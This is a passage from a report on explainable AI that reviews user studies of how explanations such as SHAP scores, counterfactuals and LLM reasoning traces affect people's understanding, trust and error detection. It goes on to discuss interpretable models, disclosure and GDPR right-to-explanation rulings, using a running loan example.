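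A few requests were for something closer to a record. After the crash videos, some participants asked whether the car had noted the other driver's number plate, which Molaei and colleagues interpreted as wanting to know whether the car had documented the event. In the EUCA study, many participants wanted a formal summary or report from the AI that they could use in discussions with other people. Neither group specified a visual format or a list of every step. Hoffman and colleagues also cite Weller, who argued in 2019 that regulators need to be able to audit a decision trail, especially when something goes wrong. This is an expert's view rather than a request from regulators.

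The evidence on visual formats is mixed. EUCA participants liked simple graphs of how one input affects the prediction, and heat maps that highlighted the most important parts of an image. But seven of the 32 found decision trees difficult to interpret, and four had trouble with graphs that combined two inputs. Some noticed that a decision tree and a set of written rules contained basically the same information. For a report, they chose the rules in 12 of 14 sets and a flow chart in 7. A provenance graph of a long agent run is likely to be even harder to read than a small decision tree.

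People have responded well to finished tools that researchers showed them, such as the panel that ranks an agent's sources, but they might not have asked for these tools themselves.

In none of these studies did a broad sample of people directly ask for a visual audit trail. The largest study, a survey of 150 people, had no questions that mentioned records. The EUCA cards did not include an audit trail either, so participants could not choose or reject one. Demand among the general public is therefore untested. A fair test would offer people the loan applicant's audit trail alongside a short letter and a counterfactual, first for a refusal they accept and then for one they think is a mistake.

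## What explanations do to understanding, trust and error detection

The explanation people ask for may not help them judge a decision. A loan officer might like a chart but misread it, or follow a recommendation more readily because it comes with a chart, even when the recommendation is wrong.

### Liking, understanding, trust and appropriate reliance

Liking is the easiest outcome to measure, because people can rate explanations or choose a favourite. Researchers measure understanding by asking questions with known answers. They can measure trust by asking people to rate it, or by counting how often people follow the AI's recommendations. Appropriate reliance means accepting a system's correct outputs and rejecting its wrong ones, so researchers can measure it only if they know which outputs were wrong.

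Suppose an AI system makes ten loan recommendations and two are wrong. An officer who follows all ten makes eight correct decisions, and so does an officer who rejects both wrong recommendations and two of the right ones. Their accuracy is the same, although only the second officer caught the errors. The first officer would get a higher trust score.

In a 2021 study cited in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026), Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people agree with an AI system more often, whether it was right or wrong. Also in 2021, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that people could predict the outputs of a simple, visible model better than those of a hidden one, but were worse at noticing the visible model's large mistakes.

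### Conclusions that an explanation doesn't support

People can read an explanation correctly and still draw a conclusion that doesn't follow from it. In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) studied this with a neural network that scores applications for a higher credit card limit. They first interviewed nine people with no training in machine learning. Each person saw three explanations of one applicant's score: SHAP scores, a counterfactual and a set of individual conditional expectation (ICE) curves. An ICE curve shows how one person's score would change if one input varied and the others stayed the same.

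For each explanation, the researchers asked interviewees which inputs had mattered most, whether a certain input had raised or lowered the score, what would happen if that input increased, and what the applicant could change to get a higher score. None of the explanations gives enough information to answer all four questions. The interviewees rarely noticed this and filled the gaps with their own assumptions.

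| Explanation | Unsupported conclusion | Interviewees who drew it |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP scores | An input's score shows what changing that input would do | 4 of 9 |
| Counterfactual | The inputs in the smallest change counted most | 7 of 9 |
| ICE curves | The input with the most striking curve counted most | 9 of 9 |
| ICE curves | The same trends apply to other applicants | 9 of 9 |

The SHAP conclusion fails for the two risk models that used only age, because they had the same score but opposite slopes. The counterfactual conclusion fails for the loan formula. If the lender tells the applicant with 75 points only that she would have got the loan without her high debt, she might think the debt mattered most, but the missed payment was just as necessary for the refusal. A steep ICE curve doesn't show that an input contributed much to a score either. An applicant with an average record of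 paying on time may have a steep curve for that input, even though it did little to set her score apart from other applicants' scores.

Xuan and colleagues call such explanations leaky, by analogy with software that hides its complexity until something goes wrong. Hiding the details of how a method works makes its results easy to read, but people need those details to know where the results stop applying.

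Giving the interviewees more information did not reliably help. When they saw all three explanations, which together answered every question, many still used their favourite for everything. One interviewee ranked the inputs by their ICE curves, saw that the SHAP scores seemed to agree, and took this as confirmation that the curves were a valid way to rank inputs. A chatbot that answered each question with the right kind of explanation did not reliably help either, because it never told people what was wrong with their earlier reasoning.

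#### A repair and its test

The researchers then built a chatbot that checks whether the displayed explanation can answer the user's question. If it can't, the chatbot says why and offers one that can. For example, if someone looking at an ICE curve asks which input mattered most, the chatbot explains that the curve shows the effect of changing one input, not how much that input contributed to the current score. It then shows the SHAP scores. A language model interprets the question and words the reply, but ordinary software calculates the explanations.

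Xuan and colleagues tested the chatbot online with 316 people, who saw either SHAP scores or ICE curves. One group saw only the explanation with a short note about what it showed. Another used a version of the chatbot that stated the explanation's limits but offered no second explanation, and a third used the full version. The chatbot groups had to ask at least five questions about each of two sample applicants. Then, without the chatbot, everyone answered ten questions about two new applicants. For six of the ten, the correct answer was "cannot tell from this explanation".

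| Help before the test | SHAP: limits recognised | ICE: limits recognised | SHAP: all ten questions | ICE: all ten questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short note | 28.7% | 16.4% | 49.3% | 40.1% |
| Limits stated | 49.7% | 34.3% | 61.5% | 49.2% |
| Limits stated and second explanation | 65.7% | 60.6% | 76.0% | 72.0% |

Someone who answered "cannot tell" every time would have scored 60%, well above both groups who had only the note. The full chatbot also improved people's accuracy on the questions that the explanation could answer, so it did more than teach them to say "cannot tell". With SHAP scores, that accuracy was 80.4%, compared with 67.6% for people who had only the note.

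Part of the improvement may come from practice. The chatbot groups spent about 16 minutes on the study and the others about 10, and only the chatbot groups had to ask questions. Practice can't explain why the full version did better than the one that only stated limits, since those two groups spent similar amounts of time. No online group received a second explanation without a statement of limits, so the evidence that a second explanation alone isn't enough comes from the nine interviews. The test also followed immediately, and people may forget the limits by the time they next see a chart.

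Most of this improvement did not show up in users' ratings. People who used the full chatbot did not find the explanations significantly easier to understand than people who had only the note did. People who learned the limits of SHAP scores without getting a second explanation rated the scores as less detailed. A company that chose explanations by customer ratings would therefore have a reason not to mention their limits.

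### Comparing types of explanation

In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, Cau and Spano (2025) asked 288 people to approve or refuse eight loan applications, after eight practice cases with feedback. Some had no AI help. Others saw an AI's prediction, its confidence and its overall accuracy, either alone or with one of four explanations: similar past cases, SHAP scores, a rule from Anchors, or three counterfactuals. The stated accuracy was 83%, but the researchers chose cases so that the AI was wrong on three of the eight.

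No type of explanation improved accuracy enough to meet the threshold for statistical significance set in advance. Counterfactuals came closest, followed by SHAP scores. A later, unplanned analysis suggested that counterfactuals improved decisions overall and made people more likely to follow correct predictions, but there was also some sign that they could lower accuracy when the AI was right. The benefit is not yet established, but it is worth testing again. Participants rated counterfactuals as harder to understand than SHAP scores, so if the benefit is real, a designer who relied on those ratings would probably have chosen the wrong explanation.

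The AI's confidence had a clearer effect than any explanation. People followed confident predictions more often and found those cases easier, even though confidence was a poor guide to accuracy. In the eight test cases, the AI was right on two of its four confident predictions and three of its four unconfident ones. Participants still decided the high-confidence cases more accurately, perhaps because some were easier. Palod and colleagues cite earlier work by Zhang and colleagues, in which confidence scores brought people's trust closer to the system's accuracy without improving their decisions.

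#### One path or the whole tree

A local explanation might also be less useful than a description of the whole model. *Evaluation of Human-Understandability of Global Model Explanations using Decision Tree* (Sivaprasad, Reiter and colleagues, 2023) compared the two for models that predict heart disease. The local explanation listed the conditions on one patient's path through a decision tree. The global one listed every rule in the tree that predicts high risk and identified the one that applied to the patient. The researchers analysed responses from 49 people, who each saw an easy and a hard version of both kinds of explanation, along with a list of SHAP scores.

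On average, participants found the local and global explanations about equally understandable, although they considered the global ones much wordier. They made more mistakes after reading the global explanations. When asked which of the patient's features the model used, they misjudged 7% of the features after easy local explanations and 13% after hard ones, compared with 19% and 30% for the global explanations.

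This doesn't show that people understand local explanations better, because the researchers defined the correct answer differently in each case. After a local explanation, it was the features on the patient's path, but after a global one it was every feature in the tree. Suppose a tree uses six of a patient's eleven features, and three of them are on the patient's path. Someone who selects exactly those three makes no errors by the local standard, but has an error of 3/11, or 0.27, by the global one. The scenarios also used different trees.

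Sivaprasad and colleagues measured understandability by asking participants to rate, from 0 (strongly disagree) to 1 (strongly agree), whether they understood from the explanation how the model would behave for another patient. A local explanation shows a single path, which applies only to patients who meet the same conditions. Yet the local explanations scored 0.71 and 0.67, almost as high as the global ones at 0.72 and 0.74. Many participants seem to have believed they could learn more about other patients from one patient's path than they actually could. All nine of Xuan and colleagues' interviewees made the same mistake with ICE curves.

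#### Text, charts and highlighting

People may respond differently to the same kind of information depending on its format. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025), 283 people predicted whether university students would graduate or drop out. They made a first choice, saw the AI's suggestion and then made a final choice. Some saw no explanation, while others saw highlighting in the data table, a bar chart or a text showing how much each fact about the student had counted.

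When the AI disagreed with them, people changed their minds 43% of the time. Compared with no explanation, the odds of changing were 6.5 times as high with text and 4.9 times as high with a bar chart, while highlighting had no clear effect. In terms of probability, multiplying the odds by 6.5 would raise a 30% chance of changing to about 74%. The estimates are very uncertain, and the true multiplier for text could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 22.

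Some of the difference could also come from the explanations' content rather than their format, because the groups with text and charts took part in a later round than the others. In the earlier round, the researchers fixed the AI's suggestions in advance and then worked out explanations to match. The later round used a real model and SHAP.

A more persuasive format is useful only if it persuades people when the AI is right. Across all the groups, people switched to the AI's answer 48% of the time when it was right and 34% of the time when it was wrong. Text persuaded people with no experience of AI in 77% of cases where the AI was right and 73% where it was wrong. It persuaded people who had used AI before less often, in 51% and 37% of cases respectively. These breakdowns are exploratory, but they suggest that text persuaded newcomers without doing much to help them tell when the AI was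 wrong.

Many participants hardly read the explanations. In 45% of cases they spent less than five seconds on the AI's suggestion and its explanation, and they spent about half as long when the AI agreed with their first choice as when it disagreed. In the later round, the researchers hid an instruction in one explanation to choose the answer that contradicted both the data and the AI. Of the people who had passed an ordinary attention check, 87% missed it. Spillner and colleagues concede that they hid the instruction too well, and everyone who saw that explanation had already chosen the same answer as the AI. Still, if people stop reading when the AI agrees with them, explanations can't help them catch mistakes they share with it.

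People's accuracy rose from 65.5% to 72.3% after they saw the AI's suggestion. But the AI was right on 11 of the 15 cases, or 73%, so they would have done about as well by following it every time.

### Judging answers that people can't check

Explanations matter most when people have to judge an answer they can't work out themselves. Palod and colleagues studied this situation with 125 high school graduates, using mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants could follow an explanation but usually couldn't solve the problem. Each judged eight answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1, four right and four wrong, and earned an extra 25 cents for each correct judgment.

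The participants were divided into five groups of 25. One group saw only the answers. Each of the other groups also saw the model's reasoning trace, a summary of the trace, a separately written argument for the answer, or arguments both for and against it.

To find out how often people rejected wrong answers, one can combine two of the published figures. With equal numbers of right and wrong answers, accuracy is the average of two rates: how often people accept right answers and how often they reject wrong ones. So

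wrong answers rejected = 2 × accuracy − right answers accepted

For the group with only the answers, this is 2 × 53.8 − 60.9 = 46.7%. The table shows this result for every group, along with the paper's own measure, false trust, which is the share of accepted answers that were wrong.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected | Accuracy | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
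| Nothing | 60.9% | 46.7% | 53.8% | 47.3% |
| Reasoning trace | 76.0% | 44.8% | 60.4% | 41.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 64.6% | 47.8% | 56.2% | 43.6% |
| Argument for the answer | 75.0% | 41.6% | 58.3% | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 53.1% | 60.4% | 40.9% |

People who saw both sides rejected the most wrong answers, but they still accepted 47% of them. The trace made no real difference to rejection. In a second set of figures in the paper, the trace group was slightly ahead of the answer-only group, at 46.0% versus 45.8%.

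Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces and one-sided arguments are persuasive but not informative, and that they increase false trust compared with showing no explanation. Their own measure contradicts the second claim, because the group that saw only the answers had the highest false trust. In a footnote, they attribute this to participants' limited knowledge of the subjects. But every group had limited knowledge, so the lower false trust in the other groups suggests that the explanations helped a little.

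With the trace, people accepted 15 percentage points more of the right answers and about the same share of the wrong ones, so the claim that traces are uninformative is also too strong. An explanation that only persuaded people would have made them accept more of both. People who saw the trace were as accurate as those who saw both sides. The one-sided argument came closer to only persuading people, because those who saw it rejected the fewest wrong answers, but even they became more accurate overall.

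False trust is a poor measure on its own because it ignores the answers that people reject. Suppose a system gives four right answers and four wrong ones. One person accepts three of the right answers and two of the wrong ones, so her false trust is 40%, and she has rejected half of the wrong answers. A more cautious person accepts one of each, so his false trust is 50%, although he has rejected three quarters of the wrong answers. Which of them did better depends on whether it is worse to accept a wrong answer or to reject a right one.

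The advantage of seeing both sides is also uncertain. Each group judged about 100 wrong answers, so the gap between 47% and 53% amounts to six or seven judgments. If the judgments were independent, chance would produce a gap that large about a third of the time. The paper's main text reports no significance tests. The results justify a larger study but don't establish that showing both sides works.

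Participants also rated whether each explanation helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. They rated the one-sided argument helpful most often (83%) and the trace least often (57%), even though a different model had written the argument afterwards. People accepted 87% of answers when they found the trace helpful and 36% when they found it unhelpful, but they judged more answers correctly when they found it unhelpful (67%, compared with 56%). Most of the answers with unhelpful traces were wrong. A confused trace may therefore be a useful warning, which a tidy summary could remove.

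### Formats for finding mistakes

Finding a mistake in written reasoning is a different task from judging an answer, and the format of the reasoning can make the mistake easier or harder to find. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) tested six formats on 50 people recruited in university classes. GPT-5 wrote all the reasoning, for problems in arithmetic, factual knowledge and logic. The researchers kept only problems that the model had answered correctly in every format, then inserted a single known error into some of the texts.

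In the table, a false alarm means that someone reported an error in a correct text. "Errors located" is how often people selected the step that contained the inserted error.

| Format | Preferred overall | False alarms | Errors located |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 6% | 12.5% | 60.0% |
| Plain step-by-step reasoning | 22% | 7.7% | 95.5% |
| Majority answer from several attempts | 0% | 12.5% | 73.2% |
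| Plan, then solution | 26% | 19.2% | 57.1% |
| Series of smaller problems | 22% | 20.8% | 90.5% |
| General template applied to the problem | 14% | 17.4% | 52.2% |

The most popular format, a plan followed by a solution, was among the worst for finding errors. People also rated it second, after plain step-by-step reasoning, for how much they would rely on it. The orderly plan may have reassured them without helping them spot wrong steps. People located the most errors and raised the fewest false alarms when given plain step-by-step reasoning.

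Preferences did give some guidance, however. Plain steps tied for second place overall and received the most votes as the best format for detecting errors. The series of smaller problems caused the most false alarms, but people located 90.5% of its errors, and it received the most votes for making errors easy to locate. The extra false alarms might be worthwhile in a safety check, because each one takes some time to review while a missed error could cause harm. In routine work, frequent false alarms could lead people to reject good answers or ignore the checks.

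Extra structure helped people notice where the reasoning changed direction, but it didn't help them agree on which steps mattered. Lim and colleagues found that people using the template format agreed least on the key step and located the smallest share of errors. This may be because readers have to check both the general template and its application.

These percentages come from few judgments. In the error task, each person saw only one text per format, and only some of those texts contained an error, so two or three people could account for much of the gap in false alarms. For the factual questions, the researchers inserted errors into only two of the formats, the smaller problems and the template, so the formats were not tested on the same errors. The large gap between plain steps and a plan is more convincing than the small differences elsewhere in the table.

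### Explanations and appeals

Unlike an officer, a decision subject who receives an explanation chooses whether to accept the decision or contest it. In a study of AI-assisted court decisions with 859 participants, explanations raised trust and lowered people's intention to appeal. Whether this is a success depends on which appeals people give up.

Suppose that 20 of 100 decisions are wrong, and that without explanations half of the people would appeal, whether their decision was right or wrong. That makes 50 appeals, 10 of them against wrong decisions. With explanations, the total falls to 30. If only people with correct decisions are persuaded not to appeal, there are still 10 appeals against wrong decisions, and the explanations have saved everyone time. If appeals fall by the same proportion in both groups, only 6 people with wrong decisions appeal, so 4 errors that would have been challenged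 are not. The average intention to appeal is 30% in both cases, so it can't show whether explanations did any harm. Researchers would have to compare people whose decisions were right with people whose decisions were wrong.

The harm is most likely when an explanation sounds convincing but contains nothing the person can check. "Your financial history indicates a high risk" might persuade the loan applicant not to complain. "You missed a payment on account 30624471" could prompt her to complain, because she can see that the account isn't hers. Discouraging an appeal can be harmful even when the outcome is right because, as with counterfactuals, an explanation that mentions only debt doesn't rule out discrimination.

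Institutions have an incentive to overlook this problem, since fewer appeals mean lower costs. An organisation that judges its explanations by complaint rates will tend to prefer persuasive ones. It could instead run a trial that includes some decisions it knows to be wrong, and measure how many of those the volunteers challenge.

### What helps people catch errors

Lim and colleagues cite earlier findings that explanations help only if people can use them to verify the answer, and that people verify answers only if doing so takes little effort. For example, if a lender's software displayed a letter about a missed payment next to the applicant's account number, the loan officer could check in seconds whose payment it was. Palod and colleagues cite a study by Kim and colleagues in which explanations from language models made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while sources and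 visible inconsistencies reduced reliance on wrong ones.

People must still have a reason to check, and those who already agree with the AI seldom do. One remedy is to make them decide before they see its suggestion. Spillner and colleagues cite an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which this and similar measures reduced overreliance more than simple explanations did, although people liked the measures less. But people can become attached to their first choice. In Spillner and colleagues' own study, those who had spent longer on their first choice were less likely to switch, and those whose first choice was wrong ignored the AI's correct suggestion about half the time.

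**Opposing arguments.** An argument against the AI's answer may raise points that people hadn't thought of. In Palod and colleagues' study, showing arguments for and against the answer seemed to help most when people thought they could solve the problem given more time. Their accuracy was 64.0% with both sides and 47.4% with only the answer. People who said they had no idea how to solve the problem did slightly better with the AI's reasoning trace (58.9%) than with both sides (56.7%). People who said they already knew the answer were less accurate with both sides (61.5%) than with only the answer (80.0%), perhaps because the arguments made them doubt what they knew. These subgroups are small, but the pattern is plausible, since people need some knowledge to tell a good objection from a bad one. A loan officer has that knowledge, and could read a short case for approval before confirming a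 refusal.

**Stating an explanation's limits.** A general description of an explanation is not enough to make people aware of its limits. In Xuan and colleagues' study, participants without a chatbot also received such a description, but they still missed most of the limits. The chatbot named the limit that mattered for each question and then supplied the missing information. A lender could do some of this in a refusal letter, without a chatbot, because it can predict what applicants will ask. After listing the inputs that counted most, the lender could explain that the list doesn't show which changes would reverse the decision, and then give those changes.

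## How much of the system can and must be disclosed

Even a good refusal letter gives an applicant very little information about the rest of the lender's system. Critics of automated decisions often ask instead for full transparency, which can mean publishing a model's code and weights, using an inherently interpretable model, or completely understanding how a trained network works.

### Three meanings of full transparency

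Publishing the code and weights takes little work, because the files already exist. Anyone with enough computing power could then run the model, try it on invented applicants and check whether a given version produced a given score. But the files would not make the model understandable. The 12 models in Young's hint experiment are free to download, and Young still had to run them more than 40,000 times to find out how often hints changed their answers. The files also wouldn't contain the applicant's data, so she would need her record to check her score. The main drawback is for the lender, whose competitors could copy the model.

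An inherently interpretable model reveals the decision rule itself. An applicant who has the loan formula can work out anyone's score on paper. Such a model takes effort to design and, for some tasks, is less accurate.

Nobody can yet fully explain how a large trained network works. Attribution graphs gave researchers satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. With a complete explanation, developers could work out how a network would behave in untested situations.

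People may also want to understand how a developer trained the model, which *Explaining Explanations in AI* (Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter, 2019) lists as a separate kind of transparency. *Fairness and Explainability in Automatic Decision-Making Systems* (Kirat, Tambou and colleagues, 2022) gives an artificial example of why this matters. A model trained to minimise the average error was right for 97% of a majority group but only 58% of a minority, while a model trained to minimise the error of whichever group fared worse was right for 83% and 82%. Someone from the minority could read every weight of the first model without discovering that its developers had chosen an objective that favoured the majority.

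### How fast a complete description grows

The loan formula's five coefficients (10, 20, 10, 5 and 30) and the limit of 50 are enough for full disclosure, because they determine the decision for every possible applicant. A complete table of scores would also be short, because three yes/no inputs allow only eight kinds of applicant.

Each extra yes/no input doubles the length of the table. With 30 inputs, it has 2³⁰ rows, or about 1.07 billion. A computer that scored a million applicants a second would fill it in 18 minutes, but a person reading one row a second without stopping would need 34 years to read it.

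| Description of a model with 30 yes/no inputs | Numbers | Whom it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Local attribution | 30 | One applicant |
| Weighted sum | 31 | Everyone, if the model has no interactions |
| Weighted sum plus all pairs of inputs | 466 | Everyone, if interactions involve at most two inputs |
| Weighted sum plus all pairs and triples | 4,526 | Everyone, if interactions involve at most three inputs |
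| Full table | 1,073,741,824 | Everyone, whatever the model |

A local attribution is short because it covers only one row of the full table. Attributions for every possible applicant would contain 32 billion numbers, 30 times as many as the table itself. Other local explanations cover more rows, such as a sufficient reason, which is a set of input values that guarantees the decision. If two inputs are enough to guarantee a refusal, they determine the outcome for 268 million rows, a quarter of the table, but if ten are needed, they determine it for only about a million rows, or 0.1%.

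Real models are usually much more compact than an arbitrary table. In a network with 30 inputs and one layer of 100 neurons, 3,201 weights determine all 1.07 billion outputs. A lender could publish them in a file smaller than most photographs, but nobody could read its lending policy from them, because each weight has no meaning on its own. The loan formula is readable partly because it is short and partly because a person can explain each coefficient, such as the 30 extra points for combining high debt with a missed payment.

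### Building a global picture from local explanations

Researchers have tried to avoid the problem of size by combining local explanations. Along with LIME, Ribeiro and colleagues proposed SP-LIME, which explains many cases and picks a few whose explanations together cover the most important inputs. A common approach with SHAP is to average the absolute value of each input's score over many people and show the averages as a bar chart.

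Such a chart can hide how the inputs work together. If all eight kinds of loan applicant are equally common, the averages for the loan formula are 17.5 for high debt, 12.5 for a missed payment and 2.5 for a short history. Now suppose a second lender uses a formula with no interaction:

Risk score = 20 + 35D + 25P + 5S

Its averages are also 17.5, 12.5 and 2.5, so the two lenders would publish identical charts. But with the same limit of 50, the second lender declines everyone with high debt, including people who have never missed a payment. Plotting every applicant's scores would show the interaction, because the score for high debt would vary among indebted applicants at the first lender but not at the second.

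A selection of cases can miss rare rules. Someone who reads 100 explanations chosen at random has a 90% chance of missing a rule that affects one applicant in a thousand. SP-LIME chooses more carefully, but it favours inputs that matter across many cases, so it can also leave out a rule that affects very few people.

Mittelstadt and colleagues compare local approximations to Newton's physics, which is good enough for most everyday engineering but fails at very large and very small scales. Experts can use it safely because they know where it fails, but people who receive a local explanation seldom know how far it applies. They conclude that most of the methods available in 2019 were at best reliable locally but misleading globally, and that a local explanation is not evidence that the model as a whole is trustworthy.

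#### Discrimination across cases

A single explanation can reveal discrimination. PPC Land's *Dutch DPA opens consultation on explaining automated decisions to individuals* (2026) describes a Finnish man whose loan application was automatically rejected. He asked for an explanation and learned that he would have got the loan if he had been a woman or a native speaker of Swedish.

Indirect discrimination, in which a neutral rule puts one group at a disadvantage, can be seen only by comparing groups. Kirat and colleagues describe the 80% rule, which US federal guidelines on hiring adopted in 1978. Under this rule, a selection rate for the protected group that is below 80% of the other group's rate suggests discrimination. If an employer hires 50% of male applicants and 20% of female applicants, the women's rate is 40% of the men's.

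Suppose 20% of the men and 50% of the women who apply to the lender have both high debt and a missed payment. The lender then approves 80% of the men and 50% of the women, so the women's approval rate is 62.5% of the men's. Individual explanations would not reveal this gap, because every refused applicant could receive the same accurate one. Publishing the formula would not reveal it either, because the formula does not show how common high debt and missed payments are in each group. To detect the gap, an auditor would need each applicant's sex and the lender's decision.

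The comparison does not settle whether the lender broke the law. Kirat and colleagues note that lawyers and statisticians dispute the 80% threshold, and that a US employer can defend a rule as a business necessity. A US claimant, unlike a European one, must also identify the particular practice that caused the disparity. Access to the model would make that practice easier to identify, so an auditor may need both the model and the outcomes.

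### Rudin's case for interpretable models

Rudin argues that organisations should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of building black boxes and then trying to explain them. A post hoc explanation that always matched the black box would be a complete model that could replace it, so any simpler explanation must be wrong in some cases. With an interpretable model, the explanation and the decision come from the same calculation.

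Rudin considers it a myth that simpler models are less accurate on structured data with meaningful inputs, such as credit records. In her experience, complex and simple methods often perform about equally well on such data once someone has prepared the inputs carefully. She also argues on theoretical grounds that if many different models fit a dataset about equally well, at least one of them is likely to be simple.

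In the loan case, for example, a rule could give an applicant one point for high debt and one for a missed payment, and decline anyone with two points. This rule makes the same decision as the lender's formula for all eight kinds of applicant, although it ignores credit history and has no interaction term. It would be a poor substitute only if the lender also used the exact scores, such as to set interest rates.

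In Rudin's best-known comparison, a list of three rules based only on age, sex and number of previous offences predicted new arrests in a Florida county about as accurately as COMPAS with all its factors. Using fewer inputs also hardly changed the accuracy of Ustun and colleagues' credit card models. Neither result shows that a simple model will always do as well as a complex one. Matching COMPAS is also a limited achievement if COMPAS itself is not very accurate, and a better complex model could exist.

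Accuracy alone may not be enough to choose between models. Kirat and colleagues describe a bank loan example in which the trade-off between the value of the loans and the share of Black applicants refused varied by model. A lender that compared only average accuracy would miss these differences.

Critics can accept Rudin's evidence and still object to a general rule. Her claim about accuracy is strongest for tables of meaningful inputs, and X-rays or loan files full of letters have no short list of such inputs. People also don't necessarily use a simple model well. In Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' experiment, participants who could see how a simple model worked were worse at noticing its large mistakes.

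Mittelstadt and colleagues defend a different use of approximations. They think approximations can be very useful to experts who know where they are inaccurate, and that people affected by a decision need interactive explanations they can question and use to contest it. Rudin's objection still applies to that proposal, because an applicant who questions an unfaithful approximation can get a wrong answer. But her solution would not remove the need for dialogue, since an applicant with the full loan formula would still need help to find out that the missed payment belongs to somebody else.

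How much accuracy is worth giving up depends on what people can do with the simpler model. Suppose a lender decides 100,000 applications a year, and a black box is right 85% of the time and a readable formula 84%. The formula makes 1,000 more mistakes, but it is still the better choice if being able to read it helps staff and applicants find and correct at least 1,000 more mistakes than they would with the black box. Rudin's milder proposal would help to settle such cases by requiring an organisation that introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task. This is a reasonable demand for credit decisions based on a table of records, because the lender already has the data and can easily make the comparison.

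### The right to an explanation under the GDPR

European law sets a minimum for what a company must explain, though it does not require Rudin's solution. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers decisions that are based solely on automated processing and significantly affect someone, such as an automatic loan refusal. A company can make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, a law authorises them or the person has explicitly consented. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Article 15 entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

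The GDPR's introductory recitals mention a right to an explanation of a decision, but recitals are not binding, and lawyers disagreed about whether the right existed. According to EU Law Analysis (2021), many scholars had expected the provisions to have no practical effect, but a Dutch court then ordered the ride-hailing company Ola to explain the logic of a fully automated decision. Uber avoided a similar order because its drivers had not contested its account of human involvement. Appeal rulings followed in 2023, so the Uber judgment is a poor guide to current law.

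#### Why a bare formula is not enough

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) settled that the right to an explanation exists. A mobile operator had refused an Austrian customer a €10-a-month phone contract after an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight. The information it gave her also suggested that her credit was very good, although the assessment had treated her as not creditworthy.

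An expert appointed by a Vienna court wanted the company to disclose the personal data it had used, the formula, the value it had assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores that the same rule had produced during the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the company's answer.

The CJEU held that the customer had a right to an explanation, but that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would satisfy Article 15, because neither is concise and intelligible. The company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which of her data it used. It cannot avoid this duty by arguing that its system is too complex. The court added that it might be enough to tell someone how far a change in her data would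 have led to a different result, which is very close to a counterfactual explanation.

The loan applicant would need more than the lender's five coefficients, although the lender might argue that they are simple enough to send on their own because the judgment refers to complex formulas. She would also need to know what D, P and S mean and what the lender had recorded about her. In a better answer, the lender would say that it used three recorded facts (high debt, a missed payment and a short history) and that it would have approved her without either of the first two. It could add that a longer history would have made no difference.

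The words "actually applied" rule out an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful. The CJEU required Dun & Bradstreet to explain how it had reached the real result, not only the favourable one it had sent. Another part of Article 15 gives people access to their personal data so they can check whether it is correct. The loan applicant could use Article 15 to ask how the missed payment counted and to see the record of it, then use Article 16 to have any error corrected.

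#### When a person is involved

Lenders cannot escape Article 22 by adding a person who approves everything. According to a legal article on Mondaq, it may even look suspicious if that person never departs from the system's recommendation. The letter that Officer 22 never opened would cause the lender a similar problem.

A company that only supplies a score can have duties too. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects about automated decisions* explains that the CJEU ruled in its 2023 SCHUFA judgment that a credit score is itself an automated decision if another company relies heavily on it when deciding whether to offer a contract. Otherwise, the scoring company could say it had made no decision, and the lender could say it did not know how the score worked.

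### Trade secrets, privacy and gaming

Explanations can reveal more than a company intends. Suppose the lender's letters include exact scores, and five applicants compare theirs. The applicant with no marks scored 10 points, the one with only a short history 15, the one with only a missed payment 20, the one with only high debt 30, and the one with both high debt and a missed payment 70. If they guess that debt and missed payments are the only inputs that interact, they can work out the whole formula. For a weighted sum of 30 inputs, 31 suitable letters would be enough. Letters that give only reasons and possible changes reveal much less, so a concise explanation can protect the lender and is also easier to read.

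Dun & Bradstreet argued that trade secrets allowed it to withhold further information. Austrian law supported this as a general rule, but the CJEU held that the GDPR does not permit such a rule. A company that claims secrecy must give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests in each case and decides how much the person may see. The person should still receive some information.

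The same procedure protects other people's privacy. A list of a year's scores would have helped the Austrian customer check hers, but it would have contained data about strangers. A court can examine such a list and release all, part or none of it.

As the CJEU notes, the GDPR allows data protection authorities to obtain all the information they need for their work and binds their staff to secrecy. A lender could therefore give the authority the complete model and the outcomes for all applicants, and give each applicant a short explanation of her own case. This arrangement protects applicants only if the authority has the time and expertise to examine what it receives.

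Companies also worry that people will game a system once they know how it works. Rudin replies that if people can improve a score without improving what it is supposed to measure, the score was badly designed. This is persuasive for lending, where clearing a debt usually makes someone a better risk, but less so for fraud detection. Uber used its systems to look for drivers who took unnecessary detours to raise fares. If Uber published the exact length of detour that triggered a suspension, dishonest drivers could stay just below it. But Uber could still tell a suspended driver which journey had looked suspicious and why, so that an honest driver could explain, for example, that a road had been closed.

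### The Dutch regulator's draft guidance

In April 2026 the Dutch data protection authority (AP) published draft guidance on how to explain automated decisions. Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM* (2026) describes two levels of explanation. Companies should always give a general (global) explanation, usually before the decision. It should cover the kinds of data they use and how much each factor counts overall. Anyone who asks should also get a specific (local) explanation that includes their own data, the weight of each factor in their case, intermediate results such as scores, and how the data led to the decision.

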